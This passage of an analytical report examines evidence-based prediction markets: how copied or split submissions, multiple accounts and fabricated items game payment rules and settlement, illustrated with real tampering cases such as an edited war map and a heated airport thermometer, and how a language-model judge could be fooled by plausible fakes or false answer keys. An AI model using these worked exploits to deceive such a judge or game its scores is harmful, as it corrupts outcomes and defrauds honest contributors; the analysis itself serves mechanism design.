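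An evidence market could use the same rule when the operator can run the evidence, such as a test question for two language models, although running the question would not expose a false declared answer. For an old laboratory result, a leaked document or an account of a private conversation, there may be nothing to run. The judge then has to rely on how plausible the submission looks, and an expert found the fake debugger session plausible.

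Even a reproducible claim has to be graded for importance. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl, most with code to trigger them. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 reports identified a real problem but most of them overstated it. Of the other four, three described no bug, and one proposed a repair that would have created the flaw it warned about. Nobody was paying for these findings, so exaggeration can occur without a reward, although Stenberg blamed the $10,000 top prize for the habit of marking every report critical. In an evidence market, the quality score R has to reflect importance as well as truth, because a judge that checks only whether items are true would overpay for a large number of trivial ones.

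Experience with bounties is a better guide to how much junk will arrive than to how much will be accepted. At curl, skilled people examined each report for hours, and the damage was mostly their lost time. A language model can judge a submission in seconds for very little money, so an evidence market might cope with a volume of junk that would exhaust a team of volunteers. But it would then depend on the model rejecting what curl's reviewers rejected, and no bounty programme's figures show that it would. Accepting a false submission could also do more harm under resolution by evidence than in a bounty, where it wastes only a reward and some repair work.

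As Bugcrowd's suspected training accounts suggest, a judge that returns a verdict on every submission also reveals information about what it will accept. Since rejection is free under the basic rule, someone could send thousands of submissions to learn what passes before submitting anything for money.

Some of the remedies that bounty platforms now favour would suit an evidence market better than others. A cap on the number of submissions awaiting review would restrain people who submit in bulk without affecting a lawyer who has one good clause to contribute. Giving priority to people with a long record of valid reports would put that lawyer at the back of the queue, although the market is meant to attract one-time contributors like her. Mandatory identity checks would make bans harder to evade, but they would also turn away people who can share what they know only if they stay anonymous.

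## Duplicated evidence and shared sources

A bug bounty can refuse to pay for a second report of the same flaw because the developers need to hear about it only once. An evidence market cannot refuse every second report, because a result becomes more believable when another laboratory repeats the experiment and gets the same result. The sponsor should want to pay for that repeat, but a resubmission of the first laboratory's report adds no new information.

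### When a second report adds something

Suppose a market on whether a drug will pass its trial stands at 50%. A laboratory then reports a test result that is four times as likely if the drug will pass as if it will fail, so the report's likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the market's odds of 1:1 by 4 gives 4:1, or 80%.

A second report multiplies the odds again, but by its ratio for a reader who has already seen the first. A copy has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, because people can copy a report whether or not the drug works. An equally strong result from a separate experiment has a ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 16:1 (own arithmetic in the table and below).

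| Second submission | Example | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same file, sent from another account | 80% |
| Rewording | A summary of the report in new words | 80% |
| Part of the same item | One table from the report, sent separately | 80% |
| Another report from the same source | A second journalist's interview with the laboratory's chemist | Usually between 80% and 94% |
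| Independent confirmation | A second laboratory's test on its own samples | 94% |

A reader who mistakes a copy of a report for independent confirmation becomes 94% confident when the evidence supports 80%. With one original and four copies, the same mistake makes the reader 99.9% confident, so they expect to be wrong about once in a thousand such cases when they are wrong once in five.

Reports that share a source are harder to value than plain copies. Suppose the laboratory's test comes out positive for 80% of the drugs that pass and 20% of those that fail, and a journalist who interviews the chemist reports the result correctly 90% of the time. One article reporting a positive test should move the market from 50% to 74%. A second journalist's article about the same test should move it to 79%, because a reporting error is now less likely. If the second article had been about a separate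 positive test, it would have moved the market to 89%. However many journalists interview the chemist, the market should never go above 80%, because none of them can correct an error in the test (own arithmetic, assuming the journalists err independently).

Wording is a poor guide to whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Two laboratories that follow the same protocol may write nearly identical reports, while two articles without a sentence in common may rest on one interview. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the quality score R could leave out questions that are close in meaning to those the market already has. This suits their example of comparing language models, where a reworded question mostly tests the same skill. In the drug market, the same filter might reject the second laboratory's result, which could be the most useful submission.

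Their proofs require only that R is never negative and never falls when someone adds evidence. A score can meet both conditions whether it gives a copy full credit or none. In the model comparison, a copy that the judge misses adds as much to R as the original did.

Splitting one item into several is profitable if the judge credits each part as a complete report. Ten tables from one clinical study might each look like a substantial finding, and they would also take up ten places in a market that closes after a fixed number of items.

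### Why people double-count

People often fail to correct for shared sources even when they know exactly how the reports overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid participants for estimating an unknown number accurately. Four computers each produced a noisy signal of the number, and a control group saw all four signals. Another group saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with one of the other three. These participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work out the other three signals and had in effect the same information as the control group.

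If the four signals were 100, 40, 60 and 40, the best estimate would be their average, 60. The second group would see 100, 70, 80 and 70. Someone who averaged those figures would answer 80, because the first signal would count for five-eighths of the estimate instead of a quarter (own example).

Many participants made this mistake, though others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Estimates improved substantially when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying signals. Most people could evidently do the calculation, but many didn't notice that they needed to. Traders in a real market would have more trouble, because submissions rarely come with an accurate description of their sources.

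In an ordinary LMSR market, a trader who double-counts evidence loses money on average. With β = 100, a trader who moves the drug market from 80% to 94% because of a copied report gains 16.25 if the drug passes and loses 122.38 if it fails. Since the true chance is still 80%, the average loss is 11.47. The forecasting side of an evidence market has the same penalty, but the payment for evidence does not, so it can reward double-counting. Someone who gets the same copy past the judge without changing the forecast earns 2.50 on average if the copy lowers β by 5 (own arithmetic).

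### Using reasons to find the overlap

Srinivasan and colleagues, whose scheme requires experts to explain their forecasts, model how these explanations expose overlapping sources. They treat each expert's information as a sum of small pieces, each known to a particular set of experts. One piece might be known only to the first expert, another to the first, second and fourth. Stated reasons reveal the individual pieces, whereas a probability alone reveals only their sum. Later experts can therefore use the reasons to separate what somebody has already disclosed from what is new in each contribution, and add up only the new parts.

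Knowing the reasons behind experts' forecasts can raise or lower the combined forecast. For example, suppose five experts have each moved from even odds to 80%, and half of each expert's information is shared by all five while the other half is theirs alone. Someone who sees only the five probabilities and knows roughly how much the experts' information overlaps should forecast 91%. If the reasons show that the shared half and each private half point equally strongly to "yes", the forecast should be 98.5%. If they show that the shared half accounts for everyone's confidence and the private halves are neutral, it should be 80%. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and assume normally distributed information, as in the model.

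An expert in this scheme earns money by improving the supervisor's forecast, so repeating what others have said should earn nothing, provided the supervisor recognises the repetition. The model's supervisor always does, because each reason in the model is an abstract object that shows which pieces of evidence the expert holds. Real explanations are written in prose, and their authors may have forgotten where an idea came from or may cite a source that doesn't exist.

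Besides the supervisor's commitment to ignore unexplained reports, the equilibrium result requires the outcome to become known, because the payments depend on it. The result also covers only experts who misreport individually, whereas a person with multiple identities can coordinate several false reports.

The model also does not allow for two people who read the same document and disagree about what it means. Hossain and colleagues regard it as an advantage of their own design that a trader whose information is already in the evidence market can still bet on a different conclusion from it without submitting anything new.

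### How a copy earns money in a data market

Researchers who study data markets have examined in more detail how to pay for overlapping contributions. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market in which shops sell records of how many people walk past, and a logistics company buys them to forecast demand for its stock. The company cannot tell beforehand which records will help, so it states what a better forecast is worth to it. The marketplace trains a model on the records, and the company pays according to the gain in accuracy. The marketplace must then divide that payment among many sellers whose data overlap.

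The obvious method is to pay each seller its leave-one-out value, which is the accuracy that would be lost if that seller left. This fails when two sellers hold identical records. Removing either one does not reduce accuracy, so both receive zero, however useful the records are.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this. Imagine that the sellers join in a random order and that each receives the increase in accuracy at the moment of joining. A seller's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders:

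Shapley value of seller m = sum, over every group T of other sellers, of [t! (M − t − 1)! / M!] × (accuracy with T and m − accuracy with T alone).

M is the number of sellers and t is the size of the group T. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of T join before seller m. The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the whole sum, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to those who contribute nothing, and gives each seller the same total whether tasks are paid separately or together.

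When two sellers offer identical data, whoever joins first adds all the value. Each is first half the time, so each receives 1/2. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one of them can gain by opening a second account and offering the same data again. Each of the three accounts then receives 1/3, so the seller with two collects 2/3. The forecast is no better than before, so the extra 1/6 comes entirely from the honest seller. With ten accounts, the copier would collect 10/11 (own arithmetic).

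An evidence market pays each item for what it adds to the record when it arrives, rather than averaging its contribution over every possible order of arrival. If the judge recognises copies, a contributor gains nothing by resubmitting an accepted item from another account. But when two honest people hold the same item, the first to submit it gets the whole payment. If an operator split the payment between them to be fairer, contributors could increase their share by submitting copies from several accounts, as they can in a data market.

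### Discounting similar data

Agarwal and colleagues repair the Shapley value by reducing the pay of any dataset that resembles others:

payment = Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to all other datasets).

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and λ sets the strength of the discount. With λ = 1, one of two identical sellers receives 1/(2e), or 0.18 of the total. If that seller adds a copy, its combined pay falls to 2/(3e²), or 0.09.

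They also give a test for any discount of this kind. Let f(x) be the fraction of the Shapley value that a seller keeps when total similarity to others is x. The discount deters copying if, for every number of copies c,

(c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x).

The seller has c + 1 accounts instead of one, and each copy adds 1 to the similarity of every account. For the exponential formula, the condition is hardest to meet with a single copy, so it holds for any number of copies if λ is at least log 2, or about 0.69 (own derivation). Their proof sets λ to log 2, which halves a seller's pay for each identical dataset in the market.

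Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) object in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* that this protection also reduces what honest sellers earn. At λ = log 2, two honest sellers with identical records receive 1/4 each, and half of the money goes to neither. Small overlaps also add up. With the same λ, in a market of 100 sellers where every two datasets have a similarity of 0.1, each seller keeps about a thousandth of their Shapley value (own arithmetic). Many datasets about the same subject will overlap at least that much.

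Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when sellers are anonymous. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both pay out the full amount and remove the gain from copying. In the two-seller example, each seller earns 1/2. If one opens a second account, the marketplace sees three identical accounts and cannot tell whether they belong to two people or three. To keep that seller from gaining, it can pay each account at most 1/4, so if the accounts belong to three honest people, a quarter of the money goes unpaid (own arithmetic). A marketplace that knew who owned each account could combine each seller's accounts before dividing the payment, but it would have to check identities.

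The discount also depends on detecting the copy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest cosine similarity as one measure, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If a seller takes a series that averages zero and adds three times its typical fluctuation to every entry, the altered series is just as useful to a model that can subtract a constant, but its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.32. If one of two sellers with identical data added this disguised copy, their total pay would rise from 0.25 to 0.35, while the honest seller's would fall from 0.25 to 0.13 (own calculation at λ = log 2).

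This does not contradict the proof, which covers exact copies. The marketplace could defeat this trick by subtracting the average from every series before comparing them, but a seller could then try a different transformation, much as someone in an evidence market might reword a document to get around a check for matching text.

### Paying for what each dataset adds

Disguising a copy is less useful when payment depends only on what a dataset contributes. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares several such payment rules, assuming that a dataset never adds more as the pool of other data grows and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original.

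Under these conditions, a seller paid by the Shapley value never loses by copying. The seller's total payment rises with each additional account, towards what the data would be worth if nobody else were selling. The first copy brings the largest increase.

The Banzhaf value is also an average of what a seller adds to groups of other sellers, but it gives every possible group equal weight. If a seller adds k copies under separate accounts, each account adds something only to groups that contain none of the others, which are 1/2^k of all groups. Each of the k + 1 accounts therefore earns 1/2^k of the original pay, and the seller's total is (k + 1)/2^k times the original. One copy leaves the total unchanged, and further copies reduce it towards zero.

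Han and colleagues also construct a Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to what a seller adds to small groups. Copying a dataset shifts the ordinary Shapley value's weight towards those groups, where contributions are largest, so reducing their weight removes the gain from copying.

Han and colleagues' worked example has three sellers. One of them adds 3 units of value alone, an average of 2 when added to one other seller's data, and 1 when added to both others' data. The table shows this seller's total pay. Han and colleagues give the Shapley and Banzhaf figures for one and two accounts, and I calculated the rest from their formulas.

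| Accounts with the same data | Shapley | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |

Leave-one-out is the strictest of these rules, but it also pays nothing to two honest sellers who happen to hold the same data.

Han and colleagues tested the rules on three standard machine-learning tasks, one predicting the type of forest on a piece of land and two classifying images from different collections. Three to five honest sellers competed with one who kept adding copies. The copier's share of the total rose on every task under the Shapley value, but copying brought no gain under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value. Leave-one-out was sensitive to chance variation in training because it relies on a single comparison between models.

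The tests used exact copies, but Han and colleagues also prove a limit on what a seller can gain by altering the copies. If each altered copy adds at most a small amount ε to a group that already contains another version, the seller earns at most ε more per account than with exact copies. The disguised series from the previous example adds nothing that a model can use, so it would earn no more than an exact copy.

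With the Banzhaf value, too, a marketplace must choose between paying out the data's full value and protecting against copies. Two identical sellers each receive 1/2 of the value. If one adds a copy, each of the three accounts receives 1/4, the most that any rule could pay without rewarding the copy. If the marketplace scaled these amounts up to pay out the full value, the copier would again collect 2/3. Without scaling, ten honest sellers with identical data would together receive only about 2% of its value. A seller could also use copying to sabotage an identical rival, because the first copy leaves the copier's total pay at 1/2 but cuts the rival's from 1/2 to 1/4 (own arithmetic).

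All these rules require the marketplace to measure how well different combinations of data perform. An operator comparing language models could similarly score different collections of questions. But with a leaked memo and an interview, someone would have to estimate how much each adds to the other, which is the original problem of deciding whether they are duplicates.

### Charging every account to take part

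Ohrimenko and colleagues remove the gain from copying by making every seller a buyer as well. For example, several hospitals might pool their scans to train a better model for detecting cancer. Each hospital brings data and a task, and pays a fee based on how far its own model falls short of perfect accuracy. It gets back the part of the fee for improvement it didn't receive, and the marketplace divides the rest among the hospitals according to how much each one's data helped. A hospital that opens a second account to submit copied data must also bring a task for that account and pay for the improvement it receives, although the hospital has no use for a second copy of the model.

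If two hospitals' models are each 60% accurate alone and 90% accurate together, each hospital pays 0.3 for its improvement and receives 0.3 for its contribution. If one hospital opens a second account with the same data, its two accounts pay 0.6 in total but receive only 0.45, half of the enlarged pot of 0.9. That hospital loses 0.15, which goes to the honest one (own arithmetic from the payment formula).

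Ohrimenko and colleagues' proof that a copier cannot gain assumes that a party's data add more value when combined with more data from other parties. Han and colleagues assume that the added value shrinks instead, and their measurements on all three tasks support this. However, Ohrimenko and colleagues note that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and in the hospital example the copier loses without it.

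The experiment testing their payments is small. One party held images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8, and another held images of 2 and 8 and opened up to four extra accounts with the same data. When the shares depended only on the model's accuracy, the copier's combined share grew at the honest party's expense. Under the new formula, the two shares stayed equal. Since the copier would also have paid more fees, copying would have lost money. In a separate test with ten parties, repeating one party's images up to 50 times only slightly reduced overall accuracy, so the assumption that copies don't change the model was approximately right.

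This remedy works where every participant wants a model for their own task. A lawyer who submits one informative clause to an evidence market has no such task, so a participation fee would only charge her for submitting evidence.

### Copying a submission before its author is paid

A participant can also copy someone else's evidence. In an evidence market, accepted evidence is public, so a judge that recognises duplicates can refuse to pay for it again. The danger comes before the verdict, when anyone who can read the submission might send in a copy and claim to be its source.

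Bug bounties usually handle duplicate reports by paying only the first submitter. An operator with a reliable clock can apply this rule easily. On a blockchain, however, transactions are often visible before they are final, and a copier may be able to pay a higher fee to have the copy processed first. The rule also encourages people to submit half-finished work, such as the premature claims that Bugcrowd banned.

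Sealed commitments prevent others from copying evidence before it is revealed. The contributor combines the evidence with a random string and an account name, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the evidence. They publish only the hash, which shows when the claim was made. Later, they reveal the evidence and the random string, and anyone can check that these produce the same hash. The random string stops people from testing guesses about a short item, and the account name stops them from resubmitting the hash as their own. The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names on the Ethereum blockchain, uses this method to stop onlookers from seeing which name someone wants and registering it first.

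Sealing evidence hinders a market whose purpose is to share information, because nobody can use the evidence to improve a forecast until its owner reveals it. The owner can also wait to see how the market moves and then decide not to reveal it, which gives traders another way to withhold damaging items under resolution by evidence. The operator could require a deposit that contributors lose if they fail to reveal their evidence.

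Sealed commitments could also help an operator recognise independent confirmation. If two laboratories seal their results before either reveals anything, neither can have copied the other's submission from the market. They may still have relied on the same source, and one person with two accounts can seal the same item twice. If the operator split the payment equally among all accounts that sealed the item, that person would get two-thirds of the payment when competing with one honest rival, as in the data market.

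## How fabricated evidence changes the market's answer

Copied evidence mostly sends money to the wrong people. When a market is resolved by evidence, fabricated evidence can also produce the wrong winner, because the operator counts every accepted fake alongside the genuine items.

### From evidence to a winner

Hossain and colleagues settle such a market in four steps:

1. Before trading starts, the operator chooses K, the number of accepted items at which the market will close.
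2. When the Kth item arrives, the operator gives each alternative a score, which is the share of the K items that support it. In a comparison of language models, an item supports every model that answers it correctly.
3. The operator converts the scores into chances of winning with a formula called a softmax.
4. The operator draws the winner at random, using those chances. Each share in the winner pays $1, and the other shares pay nothing.

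The softmax formula is

chance that an alternative wins = exp(its score / τ) / sum over all alternatives of exp(score / τ).

The operator sets the temperature, τ, which is a positive number. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring alternative very likely to win, and a high one brings the chances closer together. With two alternatives, the chances at a given temperature depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of ten percentage points gives the leader a 73% chance at τ = 0.1 and a 52% chance at τ = 1 (own arithmetic).

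### An attack with thirty fakes

Suppose a market compares models A and B on contract clauses and closes at K = 100 items. For each genuine clause, exactly one model reads it correctly, and 60% of the time it is A. The judge then accepts 30 false items from a fabricator, all supporting only B, which take the place of genuine clauses. The other 70 items split 42 to 28 in A's favour (the arithmetic here, in the table and below is this report's own).

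| | 100 genuine items | 70 genuine items and 30 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 60% | 42% |
| B's score | 40% | 58% |
| A's chance of winning at τ = 0.1 | 88% | 17% |
| A's chance of winning at τ = 1 | 55% | 46% |

A high temperature greatly reduces the fakes' effect on the lottery and the profit from betting on them. Suppose β is 100 and honest traders have moved the odds to match the genuine evidence. The fabricator moves the odds to what they will be after the fakes are submitted, then submits them. At τ = 0.1, this earns the fabricator 133.83 on average, most of it from traders who backed A on good evidence. At τ = 1, it earns 1.62. Both figures exclude any payment for the fakes.

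Honest forecasters also lose most of their pay. Someone who moves an even market to the odds that the genuine evidence supports expects to earn 32.78 at τ = 0.1 and 0.50 at τ = 1. The price becomes less informative too. At τ = 1, A would have only a 73% chance of winning even if every item supported A.

Hossain and colleagues accept a blunt lottery because the sponsor doesn't have to use its answer and could choose the highest-scoring alternative instead.

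Raising the temperature deals with the noise but not with the fakes. It has no effect on the scores, so B finishes ahead, 58% to 42%, however high the operator sets it. A bettor might give up at τ = 1 because there is so little to win, but the company that sells model B might not, since it would gain from being named the better model even if it never bought a share.

Fewer than 30 fakes would be enough. If the genuine evidence gives A a lead of d, B overtakes A once fakes make up more than d/(1 + d) of all items. With K = 100, that takes 10 fakes when genuine items split 55 to 45, 17 when they split 60 to 40, and 29 when they split 70 to 30. Close contests are the easiest to reverse, and they also give a sponsor the most reason to pay for evidence.

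### Why the bound on withholding gives little comfort

The paper's Theorem 1 limits how far a trader can shift the lottery by keeping evidence back. If |E| is the number of items the trader holds, then

total change in the chances ≤ |E| / (τK).

The total adds up the changes for all the alternatives, ignoring their signs. With two alternatives, whatever one gains the other loses, so each can move by at most half the total. A trader who holds 5 items in a market that closes at 100 can shift each model's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points at τ = 1 (own arithmetic).

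The theorem covers only withheld evidence, but the same reasoning would give a limit for fakes, with the number of fakes in place of |E| (own derivation). For the 30 fakes at τ = 1, the limit is 15 points for each model, and the actual change is 9. At τ = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 3 on the total, which is uninformative because the total can never exceed 2.

A litigator may know of only a few clauses that one model misreads, but a fabricator can supply as many as all K items if the judge accepts them.

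Hossain and colleagues advise the operator to estimate the most evidence any one trader holds and set the temperature accordingly. If that is 5 items out of 100, a temperature of 1 limits the total change to 0.05. The operator would need a temperature of 20 to keep the same limit against someone who might supply all 100. At that temperature, a model supported by every item would beat one supported by none in only 51% of draws (own arithmetic).

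Multiple identities also make the estimate unreliable. If the fabricator sends the 30 fakes from 30 accounts, an operator who takes each account for a separate person sees nobody with more than one item and concludes that τ = 0.2 is enough for the 0.05 limit. The operator then expects that no one can move A's chance by more than 2.5 points, but at that temperature one person's fakes cut it from 73% to 31%, a drop of 42 points (own arithmetic).

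### Closing the market early

The market closes at the Kth accepted item, so someone who can produce items at will can also choose when it closes. If 70 genuine clauses have arrived, a batch of 30 fakes closes the market immediately, and people who hold more genuine clauses, or are still looking for them, can't submit them. A fabricator who acts after only ten genuine items would need 90 fakes, but B's score would then be about 94% (own arithmetic).

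Filler can change the market's answer without favouring either side, because the lead can change hands as genuine evidence comes in, particularly in a close contest. If B is one item ahead after 95, five irrelevant questions that both models answer correctly would close the market with B still ahead.

An operator could keep the market open for a minimum period and count everything accepted by then. If 200 genuine items arrived in that time, the 30 fakes would leave A ahead by 52% to 48% (own arithmetic). This would help when there are many honest contributors and the fabricator has a limited supply of fakes that can pass. A limit on submissions per account would help less, because the fabricator can open more accounts.

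### How a false answer key earns the top payment

A fabricator who changes the result can also collect the payment for evidence. In a comparison of models, that payment depends on what Hossain and colleagues call an item's discriminative score, which is the number of models the item refutes divided by the number it supports. With four models, the maximum score is 3, for an item that refutes three models and supports one.

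The contributor who submits a question also writes the answer key that the operator uses to mark each model's reply. Suppose three models correctly say that a clause makes the supplier liable, while the fourth says the buyer is. With the true key, the question refutes one model and supports three, so it scores 1/3. If the contributor gives "the buyer" as the correct answer, the question refutes three models and supports one, so it scores 3, nine times as much. The false key also makes the question support only the fourth model, which it should have counted against.

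The reward for this trick grows with the number of models. With ten models, nine of which are right, the true key scores 1/9 and the false key scores 9, which is 81 times as much. With two models that disagree, either key scores 1, so the fabricator earns the same as an honest contributor, but the fabricated item supports the wrong model (own arithmetic).

If the operator rejected every key that three out of four models contradict, it would also throw out the most valuable honest questions, because those are the ones that three models get wrong. The judge therefore has to work out the answer itself, on questions chosen because language models disagree about them.

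The discriminative score affects only the payment. Each item carries the same weight in the settlement whatever its score, so a fake that earns very little can shift the result as much as one that earns the maximum.

### A price that moves without a trade

Accepted fakes can also change the price on display while the market is still open. In the automated market maker, the version in which traders buy shares,

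price of an alternative = exp(its shares / β) / sum over all alternatives of exp(shares / β).

If traders have bought 50 more shares in A than in B, A's price is 62% at β = 100. If accepted evidence then lowers β to 50, the price rises to 73%, even though nobody has traded (own arithmetic).

The formula depends on the number of shares and β, but not on which alternative the evidence supports, so the price moves further towards whichever side already has more shares. If that side is A, thirty fakes supporting B would raise A's displayed price while making A less likely to win.

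A trader who still thinks 62% is right can return the price to that level by buying 25 shares in B for 8.04, with an expected profit of 1.40 (own arithmetic).

### Tampering with the sources that settle real markets

Markets with external resolution have a related weakness. Their rules usually name a source for the outcome, such as a map, a news report or a thermometer, and anyone who can alter that source can change who gets paid.

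In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. According to a copy of the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the market would resolve to "yes" if a think tank's online map showed any part of one intersection in red by the deadline, and a later loss of control would not change the result. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a false Russian advance, the market resolved, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

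The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15 to 16 November. 404 Media puts the change on the morning of the 15th, so the exact sequence is uncertain. The institute's statement does not mention betting.

Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the total wagered at $1.3 million and the highest returns at 33,000%, enough to turn $10 into $3,310 (own arithmetic). Three days after the deadline, the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source indicated that he had been fired, but the institute did not confirm this. There is therefore strong evidence of the false edit, but the motive for it has not been established.

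The institute objected strongly to people using its maps to settle bets. It also began marking the map while staff are editing it and again when the day's changes are final. A market that waited for the second mark would be harder to manipulate with a brief false edit.

*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors tried to change a news report in March 2026. Fabian had reported for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count as strikes. People who had bet on "no" wanted him to write that only debris from an interception had fallen.

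They began with polite requests for a correction. Then someone circulated a screenshot of a fabricated email in which Fabian appeared to confirm the interception and promise to fix the article. One bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim claimed that the report would cost him and others $900,000, gave details about Fabian's family, and sent a countdown with the words "You are the only one responsible for your life".

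Fabian was frightened enough to consider revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he stood by it and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The part of this case that most resembles a false submission to an evidence market is the forged email. Anyone who doubted it could ask Fabian, and several people did. A judge that sees only the submitted file cannot ask the supposed author unless the operator provides a way to do so.

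The third source was a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. On the evening of 6 April 2026, its reading jumped from about 18°C to 21°C, and on 15 April it rose from 16°C to 22°C and fell back within an hour. Each jump set the day's high, which decided some Polymarket bets. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that bettors wagered nearly $1.4 million over the two days. Betting on each day was more than double the usual April volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

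Météo-France, the French national weather service, confirmed to CNN that it had filed a formal complaint about tampering (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). The service cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments and the sensor data, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). Engadget puts the winnings at about $34,000 and found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return them.

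The evidence for tampering is strong, but the tampering remains an allegation and the hairdryer is only a theory. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the sensor stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence with no camera covering the area, and that police had arrested no one by late April.

A meteorologist told Clubic that no other station had recorded anything like the first jump, so a rule that compared neighbouring stations could have stopped the payout. Polymarket instead moved its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April, so they still depended on a single instrument. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Polymarket's competitor Kalshi has since arranged to verify some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company. The protection this gives will depend on whether the company checks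 its readings against one another.

Some fabrications that look like market manipulation have another purpose, or none that anyone can establish. In August 2026, a 21-year-old released invented election polls under the name of a nonexistent polling firm. News organisations reported the figures as real, and the mayor of Los Angeles promoted one of the polls. WYSO's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that many people suspected the 21-year-old was trying to move betting odds. He called it a social experiment, and people familiar with his Kalshi account said the company had found no bets on those races. Polymarket was still checking its overseas platform, where users can trade anonymously.

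Votes settle an election market, so fake polls could only mislead its traders. If evidence instead settled a market on which candidate had more public support, each accepted fake poll would count towards the answer.

An evidence market is harder to swing with one fake than a market that relies on a single source. One false edit was enough to settle the Myrnohrad bet. In the example with 100 contract clauses, one fake would lower A's chance only from 88% to 87% at τ = 0.1 (own arithmetic). But altering the map required access to a think tank's editing system, and heating the thermometer would have required a trip to the airport. An evidence market accepts submissions from anyone, so a fabricator needs more fakes but can submit them all remotely.

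## Screening submissions with a language model

Anyone who submits fakes to an evidence market has to get them past the judge. Hossain and colleagues propose two ways for a language model to do the judging, one for each way of settling the market, but they did not test either.

### Two screening rules

Under resolution by evidence, the judge reads each submission together with the evidence already in the record. It rejects anything irrelevant, incorrect or repeated, accepts the rest, and gives a written reason that traders can challenge. It doesn't decide what an accepted item is worth. In a comparison of language models, the operator determines this by running the models on the question.

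Under external resolution, the judge sets the value. The operator asks it for the probability of each outcome given the evidence so far, shows it the new submission, and asks again. The submission then adds to the quality score R as follows:

increase in R = sum over all outcomes of new probability × log(new probability / old probability).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the payment for forecasts also uses, but here the probabilities are the judge's, not the market's. An item that moves the judge from 50% to 80% adds 0.193 to R, and one that leaves the judge at 50% adds nothing (own arithmetic). The screen has no separate step for rejecting junk. Hossain and colleagues accept this lighter screen because a mistake cannot change who wins.

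### What the divergence score rewards

The score, R, rises when the judge's probability moves in either direction, and it never falls. Suppose one item moves the judge from 50% to 80% and another moves it back. The first adds 0.193 and the second 0.223, so R rises by 0.416 although the judge ends where it began. This is sometimes fair, because an early trial result and a later result that reverses it are both worth having. But a fabricator could invent both items, and ten such pairs would add 4.16 (own arithmetic here and in the rest of this subsection).

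If the trader puts both results into a single submission, the judge stays at 50% and the pair earns no credit, whereas submitting only the first result earns 0.193. This undermines the paper's proof that full disclosure pays best, because the proof assumes that a set of items never scores lower than part of it. The trader does best by submitting the results one after the other, so they need not hide anything, but the credit depends heavily on how they divide the evidence into submissions.

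Items that point the same way earn more credit when combined. Moving the judge from 50% to 80% in one step earns 0.193. Making the same move in two steps, with a stop at 65%, earns a total of 0.100, and ten equal steps earn only about 0.02. Ten laboratories that each supply a tenth of the case would together get about a tenth of the credit that one laboratory would get for the whole. This is awkward for a market meant to gather many small contributions.

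The items that score highest are those that sharply change a confident judge's estimate. Moving the estimate from 99% to 50% adds 1.61 to the score, more than eight times as much as moving it from 50% to 80%. Surprising evidence deserves a high price if it is real, but a sensational fabrication would earn the same price.

Random variation can also add credit, because a language model may give slightly different probabilities when irrelevant text changes. A drift from 50% to 53% adds 0.0018, so about 107 such drifts would add as much as one real move from 50% to 80%. The operator could average several answers and ignore small movements, but this would also exclude small honest contributions.

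### The argument that junk leaves the judge unmoved

Hossain and colleagues argue that a competent judge has no reason to change its probabilities when a submission is irrelevant or already in the record. They expect the judge to use its general knowledge to discount false submissions. They add that checking evidence is easier than producing it, and cite research on models that check solutions to reasoning problems.

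A language model judging submissions can use its general knowledge to discount claims that contradict that knowledge, such as a report that water boils at 50°C at sea level. But an evidence market pays for information that few people have. Suppose a laboratory reports that a compound shrank tumours in 14 of 20 mice, and a fabricator reports the same figures for an experiment that never took place. The model can't determine from its training which experiment happened, so it will give both reports the same weight. If it gives them no weight, the honest laboratory earns nothing.

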